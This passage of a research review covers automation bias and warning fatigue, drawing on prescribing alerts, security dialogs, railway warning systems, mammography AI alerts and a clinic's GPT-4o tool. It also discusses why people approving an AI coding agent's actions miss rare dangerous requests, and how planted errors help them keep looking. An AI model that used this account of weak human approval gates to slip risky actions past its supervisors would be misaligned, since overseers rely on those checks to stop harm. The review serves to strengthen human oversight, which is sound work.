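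The evidence on what alerts achieve is weaker than their wide use suggests. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, an October 2025 systematic review of 69 studies, found that most of the studies failed its quality criteria. Only two of the 13 randomised trials concealed the group assignments from the people enrolling participants, a basic protection against bias.

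### When the alert is wrong or missing

Removing bad alerts makes the remaining ones more believable, and makes doctors more likely to assume a prescription is safe when no alert appears. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested what happens when the alert, or the lack of one, is wrong, and it provides the most direct evidence on automation bias in prescribing.

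In the study, 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree used a simulated prescribing system. Each student had nine patients, with a list of three or eight medicines to prescribe for each. One medicine on every list was a serious mistake for that patient. For three patients, the system had no alerts, and the students knew this. For another three, it correctly flagged the mistake. For the last three, it failed to flag the mistake and raised a false alert about a safe medicine. To keep a medicine despite an alert, students had to enter a reason. They could look up any drug in a standard reference, which the alert linked to. The researchers had told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check.

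| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong and missing alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine (error of omission) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe medicine (error of commission) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts helped students a lot. But when the system was wrong, they missed far more mistakes than they did on their own, and they gave up a safe medicine in almost two-thirds of cases. They dismissed 36% of false alerts and 8% of correct ones, a d′ of about 1.0, so they had some ability to tell the two apart but were very reluctant to override the system. Neither the instruction to double-check nor the requirement to give a reason was enough to overcome that reluctance.

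The reason box may even have made things worse, because students had to give a reason for rejecting the machine's advice but not for following it. Most prescribing systems that ask for reasons work the same way. They make alerts harder to dismiss, which helps when the alert is right and does harm when it is wrong. The near hard stop in Philadelphia was an extreme version of this design.

Lyell and colleagues knew which alerts were correct, so the students' reasons for dismissing them are more informative than those in hospital logs. Students who rightly dismissed a false alert often cited the drug reference, with comments such as "There is not any interaction listed on the drug information". Those who wrongly dismissed a correct alert tended to write what the drug was for, such as "vomiting", or that the patient usually took it. Citing evidence about the alert may therefore be a better sign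 of a real check than only explaining why the patient needs the drug, although the two groups' reasons overlapped.

Part of the rise in missed mistakes may have occurred because the researchers paired every silent failure with a false alert about another medicine on the same list. A student who dealt with that alert may have felt that the problem was solved and stopped looking. The experiment can't separate this effect from students simply trusting that no alert meant no mistake, though either would be dangerous in a hospital.

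If the students missed 8.3% of the mistakes that the system flagged and 77.8% of those that it didn't, alerts would reduce missed mistakes overall only if the system flagged more than roughly 41% of them. Van der Sijs cites a test in which pharmacy programs detected between 44% and 88% of 16 important drug interactions. With the worst of these programs, students would have missed about 47% of mistakes, hardly fewer than the 49% they missed with no alerts. With the best, they would have missed about 17%. People would probably rely less on a system they knew to be poor, so the real difference between the best and worst programs might be smaller.

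These students followed 92% of correct alerts, whereas practising doctors dismiss most of theirs. The students were novices, they saw only a handful of alerts, and the researchers had told them that the alerts were highly accurate. Practising doctors know their patients and have learned that most alerts don't matter. Much the same pop-up, with the same two options, is therefore likely to lead to overreliance in the students' situation and underreliance in the doctors'. A hospital that makes its alerts accurate should expect fewer careless dismissals but more careless acceptance. To measure that acceptance, it would need to add some false alerts and withhold some correct ones.

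## Why does acknowledging a warning become automatic?

People stop reading warnings because repetition dulls their attention and because they learn from experience that most warnings don't matter. Browser users who click past one kind of warning often turn back at another, so the reflex isn't inevitable. But it is hard to prevent for long, and people are also more likely to miss real errors when those errors are rarer.

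There are four main explanations for the reflex. They overlap in practice, but they point to different remedies.

| Explanation | Why the person clicks without checking | What should help if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The response to a stimulus weakens when it is repeated without consequence | Changing how the warning looks, or showing it less often |
| Learned expectation | Earlier warnings were false or harmless, so this one probably is too | Making warnings more accurate |
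| Cost and payoff | Checking takes effort and hardly ever changes the outcome | Making checks easier, or mistakes more expensive |
| Shared responsibility | The machine or a colleague has presumably checked already | Making one person clearly answerable for the check |

Some of the best evidence for telling these apart comes from computer security, because researchers there can change one feature of a dialog and test the change on hundreds of people.

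### Attention fades with repetition

The brain's visual areas respond much less to a warning the second time a person sees it, and less still after that, as Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), followed the decline over a working week. Fifteen people lay in a scanner each day and rated the seriousness of 40 computer warnings, each shown four times. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest were "polymorphic": their appearance kept changing, for example with a red background or a jiggling animation.

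The average number of times people's eyes settled on a point in a warning fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Attention only partly recovered overnight, and it declined more slowly for the changing warnings. The time it takes to check a warning can't easily explain the decline, because every image stayed on the screen for three seconds however much people looked at it. However, people need less time to take in a familiar picture, so looking less isn't a mistake in itself.

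Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that measured decisions. For three weeks, 102 students used their own Android phones to download and rank three apps each weekday from a store that the researchers secretly controlled. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must never accept, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card. The researchers had also warned them that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

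At first, the students rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55%, while those who saw changing designs rejected 76%. The rates fell this far with only about five warnings a day. Someone supervising a coding agent can see that many in a few minutes, so their catch rate may fall within a single session.

False alarms are an unlikely explanation for the decline, because more than a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission. The students hadn't forgotten which permissions were dangerous either. In a final survey, they rated their concern about the forbidden ones at 6.0 out of 7, compared with 2.0 for the harmless ones. Changing a warning's appearance didn't make it more accurate or worsen the consequences of ignoring it, so the 21-point gap between the groups is good evidence that habituation has an effect of its own.

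It probably isn't the full explanation, because rejections fell in both groups. The students may have learned that nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app. Half of the changing designs were also animated, so a slight delay could explain some of their advantage. The analysis left out the safe apps, so it can't show whether the changing warnings also made students reject more of those.

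### What earlier dialogs have taught people

People also click through dialogs they have never seen before. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, varied the design of a consent dialog for 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People accepted the dialog more readily the more it resembled a software licence agreement. Polite wording and buttons that presented the choice as voluntary made people less likely to consent, perhaps because they made the dialog look less like a licence agreement.

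Böhme and Köpsell suggest that compulsory licence agreements have trained people to accept anything that looks like one. MeasuringU's *Do Users Read License Agreements?* quotes a finding, apparently from the same experiment, that more than half of the users spent less than eight seconds on the notice, too little time to read it. As MeasuringU points out, users have little reason to read an agreement when the only alternative to accepting it is not using the software. By the time they see a confirmation step in the standard style, they have therefore already practised the wrong response many times.

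People ignore some kinds of warning much more often than others, so this reflex doesn't seem to extend to all of them. Akhawe and Felt found these differences in *Alice in Warningland* (2013), which used data on more than 25 million warnings shown by two browsers. Some warned of malware or phishing (sites that try to steal passwords). Others, known as SSL warnings, appeared when the browser couldn't verify a site's encrypted connection. The table shows how often users continued to the site anyway. The figure for Chrome's SSL warnings comes from WeLiveSecurity's *Warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70% of security alerts* (2013).

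| | Malware and phishing warnings | SSL warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox | about 10% | about 33% |
| Chrome | about 25% | 70% |

Users turned back at about nine in ten Firefox malware and phishing warnings, a far higher rate than for most prescribing alerts. Learned expectation is a plausible reason for the difference between the columns. An SSL warning often means only that a site is misconfigured, and people who have continued safely many times will expect to do so again. Akhawe and Felt similarly thought Chrome's 70% could mean either that users ignored valid warnings or that the browser annoyed them with invalid ones.

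These are field data, though, and the warnings differed in more than their accuracy. "Malware" sounds more frightening than a problem with a certificate, and people have less chance to get used to a warning they see less often. Continuing past a warning isn't always a mistake, so the figures don't measure how often people caught real problems.

### When checking isn't worth the effort

Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, tested whether people pay more attention when a careless click costs them money. Their 1,236 online participants answered a series of dialogs, each shown before an inspirational quote. They were supposed to accept messages signed by the University of Bonn and refuse those signed by "Unknown". Some participants earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each correct acceptance, up to 50 cents, and lost everything they had earned so far if they accepted a bad message.

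Compared with no bonus, the smaller bonus lowered the rate of wrong clicks by 12 percentage points and the larger one by 14. Participants who had more to lose at their first mistake were also slightly more careful afterwards. Since the dialogs were otherwise the same, this shows that people can resist the reflex to some extent when they have a reason to. The effect on how soon people made their first mistake was less consistent. Among those who had seen only one or three harmless dialogs before the first bad one, participants with the smaller bonus typically made their first mistake sooner than those with no bonus.

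The effort needed to choose an option can also affect what people choose. In a field experiment with cookie pop-ups, hiding the alternatives behind an extra click changed people's choices more than changing only the visual design did. But *Usable Security Warnings*, a set of university lecture slides that summarises browser data, reports that the number of clicks needed to get past a security warning makes little difference. The results may differ because someone determined to reach a website will click again, whereas few people care that much about cookies. The researchers in the cookie experiment also found no evidence that frequent pop-ups made people more tired of choosing.

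Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning to steer people towards the safe choice. In a field experiment, the share of people who heeded the warning rose by nearly 30 percentage points, even though the attempt to make the warning easier to understand had failed. Steering can therefore work without making people think harder, but it only helps if the machine correctly identifies the safe option. When people are supposed to catch the machine's errors, steering them towards its answer will make automation bias worse.

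### Does sharing the job weaken the check?

The evidence for shared responsibility is weaker, mainly because its effect is hard to separate from the other explanations. In Skitka's flight-simulator experiment, students working in pairs made as many errors as students working alone. Participants followed about 54% of the wrong directives. If the members of a pair had checked independently, and either could have stopped the other, pairs should have followed only about 29%. Each student may have left the checking to the other, or both may have trusted the aid.

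In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had participants search circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot had inspected the boards and marked what it found. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of the five defects the robot missed, while people working with the robot found 3.3. Both groups took their time and inspected almost the entire surface of the boards, so those with the robot seem to have looked without paying full attention.

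We would expect this if people felt less responsible, but the robot also changed the task. Once it had marked most of the defects, unmarked ones were rare, and people miss rare things more often even when they work alone. A cleaner test would keep the number of unmarked defects the same and change only who participants thought was responsible for finding them.

### Forcing people to look at the key line

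If people click without looking, a designer can stop them from continuing until they have looked. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested several ways to do this. In their first experiment, 2,277 people who thought they were reviewing online games saw a dialog asking to install software. For about half of them, the dialog listed the publisher as "Miicr0s0ft" instead of Microsoft.

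Some versions of the dialog kept the "install" option disabled for a few seconds while an animation drew attention to the name. Others required people to move the cursor across the name or retype it. The simplest showed a small pop-up asking people to look at the name and click "OK". This design was the closest to an ordinary notify-and-confirm interface, and it did so poorly compared with the others that the researchers dropped it from later experiments.

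Even people who had looked at the name didn't always act on it. Of the 96 people who had to retype the false name, 31 installed the software anyway, and 23 of those 31 could identify the name afterwards. In pilot tests, people who noticed the misspelling but went ahead often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. They were relying on another automated system for the check, and highlighting the name more would not have changed that.

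Another experiment in the same paper tested the designs after heavy repetition. For two and a half minutes, 872 people answered the same dialog as many times as they could by clicking "Yes". One line of the dialog showed how many they had answered, then changed to an instruction to press "No" to finish the study early. Only 14% of people with a plain dialog did so the first time the instruction appeared, compared with between 44% and 74% for the designs that forced attention to the line. Retyping worked best.

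Everyone in that experiment had seen the dialog many times, so it couldn't show how much the repetition had reduced their attention. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues therefore added groups that saw the dialog only a few times before it changed, in *Harder to Ignore?* (2014). Heavy repetition cut the share of people who noticed the change in a plain dialog by about two-thirds. It caused no decline with the two designs that made people swipe the cursor across the line or retype it.

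Busse and colleagues repeated part of this experiment before they added money. Their paper's counts from both studies give the following shares of people who responded to the changed line the first time.

| Design | After 1 dialog | After 3 dialogs | After 20 dialogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 2014 study | 47% | 40% | 21% |
| Plain, replication | 28% | 22% | 15% |
| Swipe, 2014 study | 58% | 58% | 55% |
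| Swipe, replication | 55% | 44% | 37% |

Swiping clearly worked better than a plain dialog in both studies, but the replication casts doubt on the claim that it resists habituation. Swiping's success rate dropped by 18 points within 20 dialogs, which is unlikely to be chance. People can presumably learn to swipe across a line without reading it, just as they learn to click "OK".

Repetition explains only part of the problem. As the first column shows, more than half of the people with a plain dialog missed the change after just one earlier dialog, as did over 40% of those who had to swipe. These experiments also can't fully separate habituation from learned expectation. The line had never contained anything useful, so participants had good reason to ignore it even if repetition hadn't dulled their attention.

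Forcing people to pay attention also takes time. They needed a median of 37 seconds for their first swipe. With practice this fell to under five seconds, still three or four seconds longer than a plain dialog took. For someone who answers 200 prompts a day, the extra time would add up to 10 to 13 minutes, nearly all of it spent on harmless requests.

### How long do the remedies last?

Most of these results come from a single session. The tests of swiping, retyping and money at stake took only minutes, so they do not show whether the benefits would last through a month at work. The three-week app experiment is a much better guide. Changing warnings still had a large advantage at the end, but the students' rejection rate had dropped by 11 points, and the researchers had needed 16 variations, introduced four at a time, to keep the warnings unfamiliar.

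An earlier design by Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón (2007), described in *Improving security decisions with polymorphic and audited dialogs*, went beyond changing the appearance by varying the form of the answer users had to give and delaying when they could give it. In a laboratory test, users ignored these dialogs less often than conventional ones in risky situations. The test didn't separate the effect of the variety from that of the delay.

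The same paper introduced "audited" dialogs, which warned users that an auditor would receive their answers. Auditing improved responses further when auditors could penalise unreasonable ones. This fits earlier evidence that accountability works when people expect someone to judge their checks. Busse and colleagues consider auditing unrealistic for much of the internet because it takes so much extra work. A company could more easily audit a sample of its employees' approvals.

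In later work, Villamarín-Salomón tried rewarding secure choices instead of penalising insecure ones. The improvement lasted even after people had gone several weeks without using the software that gave the rewards. This is one of the few signs of a lasting effect, and it makes sense if much of the reflex is learned, because people can then learn a different response. However, a system can reward the right choice only if the right answer is available to it, which in everyday work mostly means planting cases with known answers.

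### The train driver's horn

British railways have required drivers to acknowledge warnings for decades. Their Automatic Warning System detects magnets on the track as a train approaches a signal. If the signal is green, a bell sounds in the cab. If it is yellow or red, a horn sounds, and the brakes apply automatically unless the driver presses a button within a few seconds. Pressing the button also turns on a black-and-yellow "sunflower" display to remind the driver that they have cancelled a warning.

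This protects passengers if the driver has fallen asleep or collapsed. It is much less reliable when the driver is awake and used to the horn. Engineers designed the system for older signals, and it distinguishes only between clear and not clear. On a busy line, a driver may pass one yellow signal after another, cancelling the horn each time and properly continuing. At a red signal, the same horn sounds and the same button silences it. Pressing the button also cancels the automatic braking, so a driver who presses it by reflex loses that protection when it is needed.

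In October 1999, the driver of a commuter train near Ladbroke Grove in London acknowledged the warning horn, passed a red signal and collided with a high-speed train. Thirty-one people died, including the driver. Ten years later, researchers still regarded the reason he passed the signal as an open question. Analysts listed well-practised movements among the possible causes, along with the driver's inexperience and expectations, distraction, the track layout and poor feedback from the equipment. He may have cancelled the horn without thinking, or he may have thought about it and misread the signal, so the crash doesn't prove that drivers cancel the horn by reflex.

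The 1989 crash at Purley, in south London, is another reason not to blame everything on the driver's habits. Five people died after a train passed a red signal. According to the official report, trains had passed that signal at red unusually often, which suggests that something about the location was misleading. The driver went to prison, but a court overturned his conviction in 2007. Walker, Moray and Mills, drawing on an analysis of how drivers use the warning system, also argue that models of driver performance must take the situation into account.

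The report on Purley recommended automatic train protection, which can stop a train without relying on the driver's response. Britain later installed a simpler version at many signals. It applies the brakes if a train passes a red signal or approaches one too fast, even if the driver has cancelled the warning horn. This works because the equipment can detect that the signal is red. An approval gate for an AI agent often can't identify dangerous actions independently, which is why a person checks them.

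### The rarer the error, the easier it is to miss

Even someone who keeps looking will miss more errors when errors are rare. This is called the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. When half of the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When 10% did, they missed 16%, and when only 1% did, they missed 30%.

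Professionals show the effect too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a special session, where half of the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Knowing that it was a test may explain some of the improvement, but the difference is similar to what Wolfe and colleagues found in the laboratory.

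The main reason seems to be that people become less willing to report a target when targets are rare. In a 2007 series of experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that rarity shifted the criterion for reporting a target but left sensitivity (d′) about the same. This shift is partly sensible, because when almost nothing is wrong, a doubtful case is probably fine, and treating every doubtful case as an error would raise many false alarms. It becomes a problem when a miss does so much harm that many false alarms would be worth accepting to avoid it.

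People also miss some targets because they press "no target" out of habit and notice the mistake a moment later. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses that occur when targets are rare disappeared. In later experiments with harder searches, many rare targets still went unnoticed. Letting reviewers undo an approval will therefore catch some reflex clicks, but it can't help a reviewer who never saw the problem.

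The effects of rarity and repetition are hard to separate because a long run of harmless prompts involves both. In Busse and colleagues' experiment with money, people who first saw 20 harmless dialogs had a wrong-click rate 16 percentage points higher than those who saw only one. But bad messages were also much rarer for the first group, at about one in 20 instead of about half. The difference could come from habituation, rarity or both. The same is true of the declining catch rate in coding sessions.

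As an AI system improves, each remaining error becomes harder for its supervisor to catch. Sawyer and Hancock (2018) call this the "prevalence paradox" in *Hacking the Human*. In their simulation of office email, participants handled 300 messages, and attacks were more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the messages than when they were more common. A better spam filter would make the attacks that get through rarer, and so more likely to fool the reader.

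A better system is still usually safer overall. Suppose reviewers miss errors at the rates in the luggage experiment. If an AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs, 16 get past the reviewer. If a better AI makes only ten, three get past. The better AI makes a tenth as many errors, but about a fifth as many get past. An organisation that assumed reviewers would catch the same share of errors from both AIs would expect fewer than two to get past, and would trust its human check too much.

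### Planting errors to keep people looking

Many airports project stored images of threats onto X-ray pictures of real bags, which both trains and tests screeners. The system tells screeners when a threat they reported was artificial and when they have missed an artificial one. Real bombs are so rare that screeners would otherwise almost never find anything or learn how well they are doing.

The 2007 experiments by Wolfe and colleagues give some support to the idea. Several other attempts to make people readier to report rare targets failed, but a short burst of practice with common targets and full feedback worked. Afterwards, people kept reporting targets more readily during longer periods when targets were rare and feedback was absent. This suggests that occasional practice sessions might do as much good as planted errors spread thinly through the day.

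It is much harder to establish whether projected images help screeners catch real bombs, because real bombs are too rare to measure the effect. Riz à Porta and colleagues also found visible flaws in some projected images. These flaws are a problem for training, because screeners who learn to look for badly blended pictures could get very good at the test without getting better at finding threats.

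The number of planted errors also matters. Suppose a coding agent makes 10,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. Planting about 90 more that look dangerous would raise their share to 1%. Reaching 10% would take 1,100, which adds 11% more prompts for people who already get too many. Planted commands can be safe, as they were in Anthropic's test, but people still have to spend time answering each one.

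If planted errors mainly lower people's threshold for rejecting a request, as the laboratory results suggest, people will also reject more safe requests. An organisation that plants errors should therefore record how many safe requests people reject before and after it starts, as well as how many planted errors they catch.

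## Does a warning about a specific mismatch work better?

Warnings about a specific mismatch have worked better than general warnings in several studies, but not always by reducing automation bias. An alert that the person's judgement differs from the AI's pushes the person towards the AI's judgement, while an alert that independent evidence conflicts with the AI's judgement pushes the person away from it.

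| Situation | Alert when the person disagrees with the AI | Alert when the AI disagrees with other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is right and the person is wrong | Gives the person a chance to correct the mistake | No alert, unless the other evidence is wrong |
| The AI is wrong and the person is right | Pushes the person towards the AI's mistake | Supports the person's own judgement |
| Both are wrong in the same way | No alert | Can still reveal the mistake |

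An alert that a person disagrees with the AI can prevent errors of omission, because it makes them look again at something they overlooked. But it also gets people to follow the AI more often, which can cause errors of commission. An alert that other evidence conflicts with the AI's answer acts against automation bias directly, but it needs evidence that doesn't share the AI's mistakes.

### A second look at mammograms

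The largest test of an alert that tells users they disagree with the AI took place in Germany's breast screening programme, where two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations in which at least one radiologist used software from the company Vara with those in which neither did. The study, known as PRAIM, ran at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023.

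Radiologists using the software first read the images without AI marks. If they called the images unsuspicious but the AI rated them highly suspicious, the software showed an alert with the suspicious region marked and prompted them to accept or reject the alert. If they accepted it, the case went to a conference of at least three radiologists, who decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

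| Step | Examinations |
|---|---|
| All examinations in the AI group | 260,739 |
| The alert appeared | 2,233 |
| The radiologist accepted it | 1,077 (48% of alerts) |
| The conference recalled the woman | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed breast cancer | 204 |

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group (95% confidence interval for the difference 0.3 to 1.7), without recalling more women. The alerts led radiologists to find about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women, so the alerts could account for most of the difference between the groups.

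Radiologists don't seem to have treated this alert as a rubber stamp, and several features of the design probably helped:

- The alert appeared in about one examination in 117, so radiologists had little chance to get used to it.
- It pointed to a particular region of a particular image, which made it quick to check.
- About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, roughly 14 times the rate for the AI group as a whole.
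- The radiologist had already read the images, so the alert added a second look without replacing the first.
- Accepting the alert led to a discussion with colleagues, so a radiologist could act on a doubt without being sure. The conference went on to dismiss about half of the accepted alerts.

In the primary care audit of drug interactions, the share of prescribing alerts that still needed action was also one in 11. Doctors ignore most prescribing alerts, so accuracy alone can't explain why radiologists took the mammogram alerts seriously. The rarity of the mammogram alerts and the seriousness of a missed cancer probably mattered too.

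The reading times also suggest that radiologists really checked the images. They spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations that the AI rated highly suspicious, compared with 30 seconds on those it left unclassified. Some of the extra time may not have been due to the alert, though, because images with suspicious findings take longer to examine and mark.

### What happened to the rejected alerts?

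The study can't show how well radiologists judged the alerts, because it doesn't count the cancers among the 1,156 they rejected. The rejected alerts would have included about 219 cancers if radiologists had accepted alerts at random, and none if they had judged perfectly. Eisemann and colleagues planned to investigate this through two to three years of follow-up.

They state that the 204 cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, but the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Finding the cancers also may not have helped every patient, because 61 of the 204 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer that sometimes never becomes dangerous.

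The comparison is also weaker than one from a randomised trial. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination, and they could see in their case list which cases the AI considered normal. Some used the AI software for those cases and then switched to other software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the control group. The researchers had to change their planned analysis to correct for this, and their adjustment held up in several checks. The study's affiliations include Vara, which has a commercial interest in the result.

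### The cases the AI called normal

The same software tagged 59% of examinations in the AI group as "normal", and radiologists spent a median of only 16 seconds on these. If the tag made radiologists less careful, it could have caused some errors of omission while the alert was preventing others.

The software also classified the control group's images but did not show the results in the other viewer, so a rough comparison is possible. The following rates come from the study's raw counts.

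| Examinations that the AI classified as normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

If radiologists in the AI group had found cancers at the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 in these examinations instead of 20. A shortfall of about 16 would matter, though it is far smaller than the 204 cancers found through the alert. But the difference isn't quite statistically significant by a standard test, and the other rows don't suggest that radiologists passed these cases with little scrutiny. They sent just as many to a conference and recalled slightly more. Radiologists may also have switched to the other software when an image with a "normal" tag looked suspicious, which would have moved some cancers to the control group.

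Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag "may exploit automation bias" to reduce unnecessary recalls. The raw recall rates don't show such a reduction, but another experiment did find one, along with the expected increase in missed cancers. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With the AI's help, they correctly cleared 85% of the healthy cases instead of 67%, but caught only 78% of the cancers instead of 84%. The AI alone caught 69%, so the radiologists had moved towards its lower detection rate.

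These omissions are hard to prevent because they are rare. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* found that the 70% of Norwegian examinations with the lowest AI scores contained only 1.8% of the cancers that screening had detected. In the German study, radiologists found about one cancer per 7,700 examinations tagged "normal". At the mean reading time of 39 seconds, one reader would need about 84 hours to find each cancer.

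Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the images the AI classified as normal, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% in practice. A programme might therefore use its radiologists better by giving them fewer normal images and more time for doubtful ones, if it accepts a few more missed cancers. The question has become more pressing because more than half of Germany's national programme now uses Vara's software, according to the company's *Autonomous AI for European Breast Screening*.

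### Who is right when the AI and the doctor disagree?

An alert that a user disagrees with the AI is useful only if the AI is right often enough, which varies widely between systems. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, the AI's output differed from the radiologist's report in 546 of 650 scans. A specialist who reviewed the disagreements sided with the original report in all but two. If each disagreement had triggered an alert, radiologists would have learned to ignore the alerts within days.

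The balance was very different in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study of readers in Singapore. The AI was right in 55% of its disagreements with consultants and 67% of those with junior residents. The same alert could therefore help a beginner more than an expert, but it would also be more dangerous for a beginner when the AI was wrong, because the beginner would find the mistake harder to recognize.

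Even experts sometimes fail to use correct AI findings when nothing draws attention to them. In *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, radiologists could choose whether to consult a fracture-detection system. They missed 57 fractures that the AI had found, and found 37 that it had missed. A mismatch alert would have flagged those 57, along with some false alarms.

An alert with a low hit rate can still be useful. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* describes software that compared its findings with radiologists' reports on 25,104 X-rays. It found 5,289 mismatches, of which 47 (0.9%) were clinically relevant findings missing from the report. An outside radiologist reviewed all the mismatches in under five hours, at about three seconds each, or roughly one missed finding every six minutes. The reviewer may have dismissed some real misses at that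 speed. Still, having one person sort the mismatches avoided interrupting the reporting radiologists about 100 times for each useful alert.

Designers can also change the hit rate by changing how suspicious a case must be before an alert appears. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, found that AI raised the number of women recalled in some programmes and lowered it in others. It attributes this more to the threshold and how each programme resolved disagreements than to the algorithm. In Germany, the developers set the threshold so that about 1.5% of examinations would qualify for an alert. A lower threshold would have produced alerts for more cancers, but probably many more false alarms too.

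False alarms may explain why some radiologists trust the AI so little when it disagrees with them. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who used AI software to detect bleeding in the skull. About half said they trusted the AI when it agreed with them, but only two trusted it when it didn't. Just 12 thought its false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable.

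### Red alerts in Nairobi

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, has tested a design closer to an ordinary notify-and-confirm interface. Its AI Consult tool uses the language model GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes, diagnosis and treatment plan during the visit. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can choose to open. A red alert is a pop-up about a serious problem. The clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing, but doesn't have to change anything.

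The tool can prevent errors of omission. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinician credited it with helping her notice signs of an infant's heart defect that she thought she would otherwise have missed.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics. Penda randomly chose which clinicians would see the AI's alerts. For the others, the software ran without showing anything, so the researchers could count the red alerts those clinicians would have received. A visit was "left in red" if the AI's last check still found a serious problem.

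| | First month | After Penda began coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Visits left in red, with alerts | 35–40% at the start | 20% |
| Visits left in red, without alerts | 35–40% at the start | 40% |
| Reduction in diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval) | 6% (−6% to 17%) | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Reduction in treatment errors (95% confidence interval) | 4% (−3% to 11%) | 13% (7% to 18%) |

At the start, clinicians who had to acknowledge red alerts left about as many problems unresolved as clinicians who never saw an alert, so requiring acknowledgment did very little by itself. Penda then coached clinicians, discussed real cases in which an alert had improved care, and told each clinician how their "left in red" rate compared with their colleagues'. Many were surprised by their own results. The feedback also made them accountable for how they responded to alerts.

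Besides the coaching, Penda adjusted the alerts during the first month and cut the system's average response time to under three seconds. Some clinicians had been writing their notes after the patient left for the pharmacy, too late for an alert to help, so Penda persuaded them to write during the visit. We can't tell from the study how much each change contributed. Even with all of them, the clinicians who ignored the most alerts began ignoring more again towards the end.

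The "left in red" rate is also flawed because it relies on the AI's own assessment, so a clinician who follows bad advice will turn a red alert green. The error rates are better evidence because they come from independent physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool. But these physicians judged only the written record, so better notes could have made the care look better than it was. They also agreed only moderately on what counted as an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

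Penda found while building the tool that an acknowledgement step can easily go wrong. In an early version, clicking to acknowledge one red alert made the software check the clinician's unfinished notes, which could set off another alert. Penda also tried running the checks when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and it was awkward to take it back. A mismatch alert probably works best after people have formed a judgement but before they have committed to it in front of someone else.

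A later trial in the same network had less favourable results. In 2025, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without a nearly identical tool, and added no incentives to use it (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The panel considered 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about the advice unjustified.

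As with prescribing alerts, the main problem was therefore underreliance, even though most of the alerts in this trial were good. The trial provides much less evidence about overreliance, because the panel judged only 42 of the 1,000 alerts unsafe or inappropriate.

The panel judged that clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and made better diagnoses and treatment plans. But treatment failed for 2.2% of their patients within 14 days, against 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 0.77 times those in the control group (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A modest benefit is possible, but failures clearly didn't halve, which is the effect Agweyu and colleagues had designed the trial to detect.

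### Alerts that cast doubt on the AI

All of these alerts encouraged people to take the AI more seriously. A trial in Pakistan instead tested a cue that the AI's advice might be wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave six written cases to 72 physicians who had AI training. Each case came with a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation that the physicians could choose to consult, and the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations.

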